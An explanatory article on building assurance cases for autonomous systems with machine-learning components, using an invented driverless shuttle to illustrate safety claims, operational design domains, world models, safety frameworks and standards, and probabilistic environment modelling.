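# Assurance cases for autonomous systems with machine learning: from a model of the world to test scenarios and safety claims

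## What assurance cases, world models and test scenarios are

An assurance case is a structured, auditable argument that a stated claim about a system holds, presented with its evidence and assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Assurance cases help authorities in aerospace, nuclear power and health care decide whether a system complies with the standards of their field. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of arguments, each supported by evidence. Most standards and frameworks for self-driving vehicles also call for some form of safety case, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

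Autonomous systems, which make decisions without human control, are hard to cover in an assurance case, and harder when part of their software comes from machine learning. In one proposal, engineers model the system together with its target world, the part of the real world in which it will operate, including the people and other systems there. They then derive test scenarios from the model and link each test result to a claim.

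In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed urban route, much of it lined with parked vehicles. Cameras film the road, a neural network trained on labelled images detects pedestrians, and conventional software brakes when the network detects one in the shuttle's path. Nobody on board can take over. The hazard is that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle and the shuttle hits them.

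### The parts of an assurance case

An international standard names the parts of a case: one or more top-level claims, an argument that supports them, the evidence under the argument, and explicit assumptions. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, take this definition and divide the argument into reasoning steps. Each step is a conditional: if the sub-claims are true and the assumptions hold, then the higher claim is true. A very small case for the invented shuttle could run:

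- Claim: the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.
- Argument: it will stop if the detector reports the pedestrian in time and the brakes respond to the report.
- Evidence: the results of the detector tests and the brake tests.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* calls for a claim to be a single unambiguous statement, with a subject and a verb, that is either true or false. "Pedestrian safety" can be a heading but not a claim, because it is neither true nor false.

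Assumptions cause more trouble because they are often built into equipment and go unnoticed. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects factory workers. The camera works only if body heat shows through the workers' clothing, so the safety argument may lead to restrictions on what they wear. A factory can enforce such restrictions, but a shuttle operator cannot do the same with pedestrians, so any assumption about their clothing would have to match what people already wear on the street.

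Engineers commonly draw cases in one of two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes the rules of GSN as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram has goals (the claims), strategies (how a goal follows from the goals below it), solutions (pointers to the evidence), and separate symbols for context, justification and assumption. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for a drawing tool, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". CAE comes from the London consultancy Adelard and has only the three elements in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example of a claim, so a claim need not be about the whole system. The three lines above are in CAE form. In GSN,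 the claim would become a goal, the argument a strategy and the evidence a solution pointing to the test reports.

### Operating conditions and scenarios

As it stands, the claim about the invented shuttle covers midnight, snow and any speed. Engineers narrow it with an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed the system, such as road type, weather and speed. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) gives the example "on a freeway, in daylight". The shuttle's ODD would be its fixed route, in daylight, without snow, below a low top speed. A narrow ODD makes the argument easier but the vehicle less useful. It also does not specify everything the shuttle may encounter. For example, a person with an umbrella may walk along the route in daylight, whether or not anyone considered umbrellas when writing the ODD.

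The ODD sets limits on the operating conditions, while a scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time. An abstract scenario leaves values open. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle at some distance ahead of the shuttle. In a concrete version, the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h on a dry road when an adult steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second, and every other value is also fixed, including the light and the colour of the adult's coat. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and a single abstract scenario contains an unlimited number of them.

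### Why machine learning breaks the usual chain

With conventional software, engineers write a requirement, programmers write code to meet it, and testers check the code against it. An assessor who doubts a result can trace it back through these steps. This isn't possible with the pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead define the function by examples, using a vast number of images in which people have labelled the objects. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output agrees with the labels. According to *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), developers can then only hope that a system that works on its training examples will also work on all similar ones.

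The problem starts before training, with the specification. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines a semantic gap as the difference between what the designers intend the system to do and what they write in its specification. The paper gives three causes. A city street is too varied and changes too much for anyone to describe it completely. The system is complex, has technical limits and may change with use. It also takes over decisions that people used to make with judgement that no one had to write down. A specification for a car with a driver can leave awkward situations to the driver, but the shuttle's specification has to cover them all, including those with no completely safe option.

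When a system learns from examples, developers no longer need to write the specification, but Burton and colleagues argue that engineers must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is as hard as writing the intention down. They imagine a detector that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign in the next, although a person could not tell the two frames apart. In practice, the examples serve as part of the specification. If the training images contain nobody half hidden behind a van, nothing the developers produced settles whether the detector should report such a person, even if the answer is obvious to everyone involved.

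Researchers disagree about how serious a problem this is for assurance. Jha and colleagues hold that a neural network is doing sophisticated curve fitting, so its success on new images depends on the world being smooth in the same way as the curve. They point out that safety-critical systems often fail in cases unlike their neighbours. As evidence they cite adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. These show that a classifier can get one image right and a nearly identical one wrong, but they are weaker evidence about how often it gets an ordinary street wrong, because somebody constructed them on purpose.

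According to Adler and Klaes, common classifiers get between one case in ten and one in a thousand wrong, while the strictest level in the functional safety standards allows at most one failure in ten thousand demands. The comparison is rough because a detector processes many images of the same pedestrian each second and may recover from one bad frame. However, if a van hides her in one frame, it probably hides her in the next as well.

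Bloomfield and Rushby place the responses on a spectrum. In what they call the dependability perspective, at one end, strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Engineers cannot understand a trained network that well, so they should surround it with simpler components that they can assure. In the trustworthiness perspective, at the other end, careful development, analysis and testing can give some assurance of the learned component itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the trustworthiness perspective. It describes a process for generating evidence while developers build the component, and provides argument patterns in which to use that evidence.

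### Three things that go by the name "world model"

Both camps rely on models of the world, but in writing about assurance, "world model" can mean an engineering document, a data structure inside the vehicle or a trained network that produces video. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and use them to try out actions.

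The environment model is an engineering document that explicitly models the target world. Engineers use it to find hazards, derive scenarios and state assumptions. For the invented shuttle, it would contain the lanes, the rows of parked vehicles, the pedestrians behind them, the light, and how these affect one another. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) uses "world model" in roughly this sense. Its world model is built on a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify which causes which, and describes the circumstances under which a system can operate safely. The paper proposes using it to close the semantic gap.

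The shuttle also carries a runtime world model, the picture of its surroundings that it builds from its sensors and acts on. A thermostat or a cruise control doesn't need one, because its designers worked out the physics beforehand and put only the resulting control law into the device. An autonomous vehicle has to build most of its model while driving. Jha and colleagues compare this model to an annotated map, with a list of nearby objects and the position, size, speed, type and likely intention of each.

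The fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in March 2018 shows how a runtime world model can fail while the sensors work. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the world model never contained a person crossing the road. The software first classified her as a vehicle. Then, using lidar (ranging by laser), it switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

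Finally, a learned simulator is a model trained on data to generate how a scene unfolds. Most of the recent publicity about world models concerns learned simulators. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces them from compact models for control to systems such as GAIA-2, which generates matching views of a driving scene for several cameras. Testers can use a learned simulator to produce scenes for the shuttle to react to. Developers can also build one into a vehicle to help it plan, and then the tests have to examine the simulator too.

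Suppose the safety case for the invented shuttle claims that the shuttle keeps at least one metre away from every pedestrian in its world model. If "world model" means the environment model, the claim covers the person hidden behind the van. But if it means the runtime world model, the claim covers only the people the detector has reported, and it remains true even if the shuttle hits someone the detector missed. An assessor could accept the claim under one meaning using evidence gathered for the other.

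Jha and colleagues require that any action that is safe according to a runtime world model also be safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold, so the shuttle may brake for a pedestrian who is not there. Testing this property requires something to compare the model with. If that is a learned simulator, the test shows only that two models match, and both may have learned from the same recordings. A simulator trained to produce likely scenes will also rarely produce a pedestrian emerging from between two vans. Ma and colleagues give the example of a left turn across traffic, where the most likely future is an empty crossing but the possibility of a hidden pedestrian should decide whether the car accelerates. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to establish that a learned simulator is safe to rely on. Yu (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review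 of 163 works.

The word "model" can cause confusion because scientists use models to describe how the world is, while engineers use them to prescribe how it should be. Rushby discusses this observation in the slides *Models, Perception, Validation* (2022). A system's designers have a prescriptive model of it, but assurance needs a descriptive model of the world with the system in it. If the brakes respond more slowly than the design prescribes, engineers fix the brakes, but if a pedestrian does something that the environment model excludes, they have to fix the model.

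Careful wording in the safety case does not entirely remove the problem. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that perception software, simulations, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different interpretation of uncertainty, operating limits or acceptable risk. "Poor visibility" might be defined as a distance in metres in the environment model and as a drop in image contrast in the shuttle's monitor. Someone then has to show that the two correspond.

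### Claims that a scenario can show to be false

An assurance case is semantically meaningful when the terms in its claims refer to things in the environment model and a scenario can show a claim to be false. "The detector is robust" meets neither condition, because it doesn't specify a situation and a developer can dismiss any bad result as outside what "robust" meant.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* proposes a way to automate the first half of this test. Its method identifies the objects, properties and environment in each statement of a case and writes the case as logical rules. A program can work out from the rules whether the top-level claim follows and which scenarios would violate a stated constraint, but it cannot determine whether the rules are true of a particular street. Jha and colleagues make a similar demand of the world model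 that the vehicle uses at runtime. A safety requirement will be something like "don't hit a pedestrian", so the model must represent pedestrians fairly directly, and not only through variables learned by a network.

The claim in the three-line case above passes the test, but it is false. Suppose the pedestrian steps out one metre ahead of the shuttle when it is travelling at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. Stopping from a speed *v* within a distance *d* requires a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which here is about 15 metres per second squared, or one and a half times gravity. Ordinary tyres do not grip that well even on a dry road, so the shuttle could not stop in time even if its detector and brakes reacted instantly. The engineers can lower the speed beside parked vehicles, keep the shuttle further from them, or restrict the claim to pedestrians who appear beyond a stated distance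 and argue separately about the rest. A vaguer claim would have given them no reason to do any of this. If they had claimed only that collisions are rare, a single bad run would not have refuted the claim, and they would also have needed to know the exposure, which is how often the shuttle meets this kind of situation per kilometre or per hour.

The engineers start with a claim and build an environment model that contains everything the claim mentions. From the model they derive abstract scenarios, and from those the concrete ones to run. A rule fixed in advance, the test oracle, determines whether each run passes or fails, and the results become evidence for a conclusion about the claim. That conclusion covers every trip the shuttle will make on its route, but the scenarios are only a small selection of situations that people thought to put in a model. Real-world driving can't settle the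 matter instead, because the distance required is infeasibly large. From the dependability perspective, passed scenarios cannot support the conclusion at all for a learned detector, so the shuttle needs some other protection that its engineers can assure. From the trustworthiness perspective, they can partly support it, and the dispute is over how much.

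## Stating the safety claim and drawing the system boundary

The claim that the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian was precise enough to refute with a short calculation. It would still be a poor top claim because it covers only one kind of accident and allows no failures. The top claim of a safety case has to state how much harm is acceptable. To write one, engineers need to specify the system, its use, the place, the harm, a threshold, and how confident they are that the system meets that threshold.

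### A top claim for the shuttle

A later paper by Burton and colleagues (2026) cites an average of 3.85 million km between collisions from German crash statistics. With that figure as the target, the claim for the invented shuttle could read: "With 95% confidence, the shuttle service averages less than one collision with a person or vehicle per 3.85 million km when carrying passengers on its fixed route in daylight, without snow and at no more than 20 km/h."

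| Part | In the shuttle's claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | the shuttle service, with its staff and depot | a crash caused by a dirty camera lens counts as the cleaner's problem |
| Use | carrying passengers | runs with an empty shuttle count as evidence |
| Place | the fixed route, daylight, no snow, 20 km/h | results from an easier street count as evidence |
| Harm | a collision with a person or vehicle | the operator can decide after a crash whether it counted |
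| Threshold | less than one per 3.85 million km | no result can refute the claim |
| Confidence | 95% | one month without a collision seems to be enough |

The place where a system operates includes the people there. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that hospitals would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients. A shuttle tested outside an office park has the same problem if its route passes a primary school.

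Choosing a different harm can change the threshold by a factor of more than 100. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives US rates of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million vehicle miles, or roughly one every 770,000 km, and 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 115 to 146 million km. The German figure is five times the US distance between police-reported crashes, but this is weak evidence of which country has better drivers, since the two figures may not count the same crashes. If the shuttle scrapes a parked van, its log will record the contact, but a human driver might never report the same scrape. The engineers therefore have to count the shuttle's collisions by the same rule used in the statistics behind their threshold.

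The confidence level determines how much evidence the claim needs. If collisions occur independently and at a constant average rate of one per 3.85 million km, the probability of driving *d* million km without one is e^(−*d*/3.85). This falls to 5% at about 11.5 million km, so the operator would have to drive that far without a collision to support the claim by driving alone. At 200 km a day per vehicle, this would take one shuttle 158 years or ten shuttles 16 years, and their software could not change during that time.

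A common error is to set a threshold that no evidence could support, because a stricter number looks more responsible. If the engineers promised one collision per 38.5 million km, the ten shuttles would need 158 years of driving to support the claim. An assessor who accepted it would be relying on something other than the driving record, and the engineers have to state in the case what that is. They can instead split the claim into smaller ones that they can test, or begin with a weaker claim about a short trial.

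### Ways of setting the threshold

Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for risk acceptance criteria: an existing system to compare with, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting well. Safety engineers have long used general rules to turn this information into a threshold, but each rule leaves something out.

British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They may stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For the shuttle, ALARP would mean asking whether a second kind of sensor is worth its price, and asking again when the price falls. ALARP does not by itself provide a numerical claim that a test could refute, and its result depends on which improvements the assessors thought to cost.

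French railway engineers use a rule that a new system must be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. This rule gives a numerical target if a comparable system exists. If the shuttle replaces a bus with a professional driver, an average over all German drivers is too lenient. A national average also includes motorways, where cars meet hardly any pedestrians.

In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving called for a positive risk balance, meaning less harm in total than human drivers cause. Because a total does not show who is harmed, a shuttle that prevented ten passenger injuries but caused five pedestrian injuries would pass, although the pedestrians never chose to ride in it. Both comparative rules also allow an operator to skip an inexpensive fix once the average is good enough, and ALARP does not allow this. It therefore makes sense to set the upper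 limit on risk by comparison and apply ALARP below it, with separate limits for passengers and pedestrians.

### What belongs inside the boundary

A threshold applies to whatever the engineers count as the system. In *TIGARS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend starting from the service, then assigning requirements to vehicles and components. The service includes roadside sensors and cloud systems as well as vehicles, and it can fail in ways that no single vehicle can, such as a city-wide loss of transport.

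The system boundary should include the people who run the shuttle because their work affects how it behaves. They clean the cameras, install updates and decide whether to suspend the service when snow is forecast. If a remote operator checks what the detector reports, the case has to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about cancer screening, where the requirements on the software depend on how closely a clinician reviews its output.

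Passengers belong inside the system boundary because braking can hurt them. To stop from 20 km/h within four metres, the shuttle must decelerate at about 3.9 metres per second squared, hard enough to throw a standing passenger to the floor. If the engineers considered only the vehicle and the pedestrian, they would record this stop as a success. The top claim above has the same flaw because it covers only collisions, so the operator would need a second claim about falls.

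Other road users react to what the shuttle does. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats false detections as a safety matter because a vehicle that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision or prompt another driver to overtake suddenly. Infrastructure also affects safety. If the council allows taller vans in the parking bays, they will block more of the cameras' view, even though the shuttle hasn't changed.

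The operator does not control the council and so cannot claim in the safety case that the bays will stay as they are. The operator can include this as an assumption, name the person who checks it, and specify what the shuttle does when it no longer holds. Without these steps, drawing the system boundary more tightly makes the safety case look stronger without making the street any safer.

### Four frameworks, from the service to the neural network

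TIGARS, a British and Japanese project, produced an outline case in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. It starts from the claim that the system meets its key properties, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge is vague. They make the claim more precise through a step called concretion, which here defines the system and the properties that matter. The case then addresses how much trust the system needs, whether it is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will remain so. Further down, the engineers divide the system into components before they divide the claim into properties such as timing and reliability, because safety is a property of the whole system, not of individual components. For each component, they claim that its required behaviour is defined and valid, that it behaves that way when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. The outline also needs claims about the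 competence of the organisation and its suppliers.

York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, SACE (2022), covers the whole system and supports the claim that it is safe enough in its operating context. Engineers define that context and look for scenarios in which a decision by the system would be hazardous. They write a safe operating concept that states how the system will deal with these scenarios, derive safety requirements from it and carry the requirements through the design. They also look for hazardous failures that the design introduces, plan for the system leaving its operating context, and verify the result.

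AMLAS, also from York, applies once system engineers have allocated safety requirements to a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The top claim is that the component satisfies those requirements in the defined environment. The AMLAS argument pattern pairs this claim with an explicit assumption that the system-level analysis has identified the right requirements. If that analysis overlooked people behind vans, even a perfect AMLAS case would not support a safety claim about the shuttle.

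The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument is the widest of the four. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose it for AI systems in general in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. It combines SACE and AMLAS with an argument about whether using the system is ethically acceptable, including how its benefits and risks are distributed among different people. It also covers general-purpose AI models, whereas AMLAS is mainly for components that developers train on labelled examples for one task.

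| Framework | Subject of the claim | The claim for the invented shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| BIG | the decision to use the system | Running the shuttle on this street is justified, including to the pedestrians who bear part of the risk. |
| TIGARS | the service over time | The shuttle service meets its collision target at launch and will continue to meet it. |
| SACE | the system in its context | The shuttle is safe enough on its route and copes if it starts to snow. |
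| AMLAS | the learned component | The detector meets the requirements that the engineers derived from the shuttle's hazards. |

The frameworks overlap and can be used together. AMLAS alone would leave a team without a top claim about the shuttle, and the TIGARS outline alone would give it little guidance on training data.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

Paterson and colleagues use a stop sign to show how engineers can derive a component's requirements from a hazard. A vehicle that misses the sign may enter a junction at speed and crash. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide that number by the number of signs a vehicle encounters in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so they also work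 out how many frames the detector must get right, and at what distance from the sign, given the vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking.

The detector must therefore detect any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The paper gives no figures for the steps that lead to the 95% requirement, so a reader cannot check whether it is strict enough.

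The engineers of the invented shuttle could reserve a quarter of the permitted collisions for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, which allows one such collision per 15.4 million km. If the shuttle encounters one such pedestrian every 500 km, at most one encounter in 30,800 may end in a collision. Part of this allowance must cover failures of the brakes and the planning software, which leaves the detector about one failure in 60,000 encounters.

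When the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the shuttle needs about five metres to stop at a firm but tolerable 3 metres per second squared. It covers the other seven metres in about 1.25 seconds before it must brake, and in that time a camera running at ten frames per second takes 12 frames. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would almost never miss all 12. But the miss rate would also be 5% if one encounter in 20 involved a dark coat against a dark van, and the detector missed every frame of those encounters and none of the others. It would then fail 3,000 times as often as the allowance permits.

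This is why a claim about a component cannot replace a claim about the system. An assessor who knows that the detector finds pedestrians in 95% of frames still cannot tell how often the shuttle hits someone. A claim about a component can also make the system look worse than it is. At ten frames per second, the stop-sign detector's 1% limit permits a false sign every ten seconds on average. A vehicle that braked for each one would be unusable, but software that combines several frames can discard most of them. Hawkins and colleagues similarly allow engineers to require less of a learned component when a conventional one backs it up.

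Developers then have to turn the component requirements into quantities they can measure on a dataset. Paterson and colleagues replace the three stop-sign requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and the fit of the detector's boxes. They require the developers to justify this number against the original three requirements. The justification is necessary because a detector that finds 90% of the signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, can score 0.90 while failing the original 95% requirement.

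An example in the AMLAS guidance is riskier still. The engineers first require the detector to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. For the neural network, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so the miss does not break this rule. The rule is of little use without a requirement that Hawkins and colleagues add later, to identify any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

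### The "4+1" principles applied to learned components

Researchers at York have distilled software safety standards from several industries into the "4+1" principles, four about the software and one about confidence. Each is harder to follow when the software is a trained neural network.

- Engineers must define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards. Developers of learned components usually report overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, and require measures tied to the outputs that matter for safety.
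- The requirements must keep their intent as engineers break them down. The intent can disappear in a single step, as with the pedestrian boxes. The semantic gap makes this hard to notice, because part of the intent was never written down.
- The software must satisfy its requirements. In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues judged that verification techniques for machine learning were not mature enough to support claims about a component's behaviour. Test scores also depend on the labels. In one study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.
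- Engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. Reviewers can look for it in conventional code, but they can't read it off a network's weights. AMLAS has engineers analyse the network's outputs for new kinds of failure and report these to the team that analyses system hazards.
- Confidence in all of this must be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. Conventional standards handle this by prescribing more rigorous methods for more critical software. For learned components there is less agreement on which methods earn more confidence, or how much.

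The first two gaps are about deciding what to test for, and a better network does not close them. The third concerns the tests and may narrow as methods improve.

### What standards and law require in late 2026

ISO 26262, the older functional safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can occur while every part works as designed, such as the shuttle's detector missing a pedestrian. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the subject of ISO 21448 as function that is correct but inadequate. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO 21448 requires measures in design, verification and validation, and further activities once the vehicle is in operation. The same paper describes ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) as a framework for building safety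 assurance claims about AI in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore the closest of the ISO documents to AMLAS.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. ISO 34502 (2022) describes a scenario-based process for evaluating safety, but it covers only limited-access highways, so the shuttle's engineers could use the method without claiming compliance. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe how to build the product. None of these documents gives a number of kilometres that the shuttle's engineers could use in their claim.

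In June 2026, the United Nations body for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving, in two versions for two international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists one version as UN Regulation No. 185. The rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need audited safety management throughout the system's life, and virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least match a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that the draft sets no single performance metric. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that Francois Guichard, secretary of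 the working party behind the rules, expects them to enter into force in January 2027.

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for comparable transport services. At 20 km/h, this is one death per 200 million km, about 50 times the distance in the shuttle's claim. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that no unreasonable risk remains.

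In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Bourne, 2026) reports that the draft has ten principles and that its consultation ran until 9 September 2026. Ministers still had to lay the final statement before Parliament. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* explains that the draft does not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person, because other rules will deal with it. If a safety case for a car with a driver's seat followed only these principles, its system boundary would therefore be missing this handover.

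The Act combines two of the thresholds described above. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make the roads safer overall. The shuttle's threshold of 3.85 million km comes from crash statistics that include careless and drunk drivers, so it is probably too lenient for both the British and UN tests. There is no agreed figure for how far a careful and competent driver travels between collisions on a street lined with parked vans, so the shuttle's engineers would have to estimate it and defend the estimate in the case.

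## Modelling the world the system will operate in

The top claim for the invented shuttle limits the service to one route, in daylight, without snow and at no more than 20 km/h. It does not exclude heavy rain. Whether to exclude it depends on how rain affects the road surface, the cameras and the people on the street. Engineers record such relationships in the environment model, which can take several forms, from a list of conditions to a set of equations. More expressive forms take more work and require the engineers to make more assumptions.

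### Lists of operating conditions

The simplest environment model is a list of attributes and their permitted values. The shuttle's list would start with "road: urban street", "light: daylight" and "snow: none". Published taxonomies supply the headings. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites the British PAS 1883 (2020), a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2020), and ISO 34503 (2023), which sorts the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. ASAM OpenODD is a machine-readable format for operational design domains.

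An operator can use such a list to check whether the shuttle may drive right now, provided that every limit is measurable. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily a limit can be ambiguous. One American definition of heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm an hour, while the German weather service's starts at 10 mm. At 9 mm an hour, a shuttle that may not drive in heavy rain would have to stop under the American definition but could continue under the German one.

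A list of permitted conditions does not show how often the conditions occur, which ones occur together, or how they affect the vehicle. If it permits rain and 29 km/h, it permits both at once. Engineers can add a line forbidding the combination, but only if they already know from another source that it is dangerous.

Experts usually write these lists. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead proposes deriving the ODD from data alone, using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. The method does not depend on what experts remember, and it is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same ODD. However, data alone cannot show whether a condition nobody recorded is dangerous or merely rare.

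### Layered ontologies

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Where a list has the entries "parked vehicles: yes" and "pedestrians: yes", an ontology can also express that a parked van may stand between a pedestrian and a camera. Automotive engineers often arrange the vocabulary in six layers:

| Layer | On the invented shuttle's street |
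|---|---|
| Road network and traffic guidance | lanes, signs, a painted crossing |
| Roadside structures | house fronts, a bus shelter |
| Temporary changes to the first two layers | roadworks |
| Dynamic objects | the shuttle, vans, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Environmental conditions | light, rain |
| Digital information | radio messages from a traffic light |

Engineers can use an ontology to sort every situation it covers into classes. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) does this for driverless trains. He builds a track from segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and divides lengths and curvatures into ranges such as "short" or "very curved". He describes signals by type, state and position along the track. Any real stretch of line then falls into exactly one class. On the shuttle's route, one class might be "adult behind a van,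 10 to 15 metres ahead, rain".

The SOCA framework for analysing driving domains sorts behaviour in a similar way. Engineers divide a road layout into zones, list what may occupy each zone, and decide what the vehicle should do in each resulting class of situations. On the shuttle's street, the zone behind a van would need the value "unknown" as well as "empty" and "occupied", because the cameras cannot see into it. Engineers could easily leave that value out, and the specification would then class a zone with an unseen pedestrian as empty.

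Engineers can use an ontology to find out which situations are possible and whether they have forgotten a combination of things they know about, but not which situations are likely. Wiesbrock gives the example that summer is warmer than winter, which a traditional ontology cannot represent because it is a tendency, not a logical rule.

### Adding probabilities

A Bayesian network can represent tendencies. It is a graph in which each node is a variable, arrows run between nodes without forming a loop, and every node has a table with the probability of each of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the matching table entries:

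P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Engineers can use this formula to calculate how often conditions occur together, and how likely a failure is when they observe some of those conditions.

Wiesbrock uses an image classifier to explain why frequencies matter. The classifier correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With three dogs for every four cats, roughly the German ratio according to Wiesbrock, the accuracy is 90.7%. If a shuttle performs worse in rain, its test score likewise depends on the share of rainy runs. To turn that score into a collision rate, its engineers need to know how often it will drive in rain on its actual route.

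The tables soon become too large to maintain. Wiesbrock therefore has modellers state how often each value occurs on its own and describe the dependencies between variables as functions. An algorithm then computes a complete Bayesian network from these. If the modellers change a range of values, the algorithm recalculates the tables, but it cannot supply a dependency they forgot. Suppose it rains during 10% of the shuttle's trips and half of the pedestrians wear dark coats. Given only these figures, dark coats and rain could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 10% of encounters.

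Engineers must also decide how finely to divide the situations. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system's failure rate is probably the same for all cases within a class. By this rule, "pedestrian beside a van" is too coarse for the shuttle if the detector misses only pedestrians in dark coats against dark vans. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly apply the rule systematically with realistic resources, but he argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. This is reasonable for estimating overall accuracy, but more doubtful for a detector that may fail in only one encounter in 60,000. A model can be nearly right about ordinary days and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the frequency of the rare combination that causes the failures.

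### When correlation recommends the wrong fix

In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from cause to effect. Other Bayesian networks do not have this restriction. For example, a network with an arrow from an object's brightness to its detection by a camera can contain the same probabilities as one with the arrow reversed, even though making the object brighter may change whether the camera detects it, and detecting it does not make it brighter.

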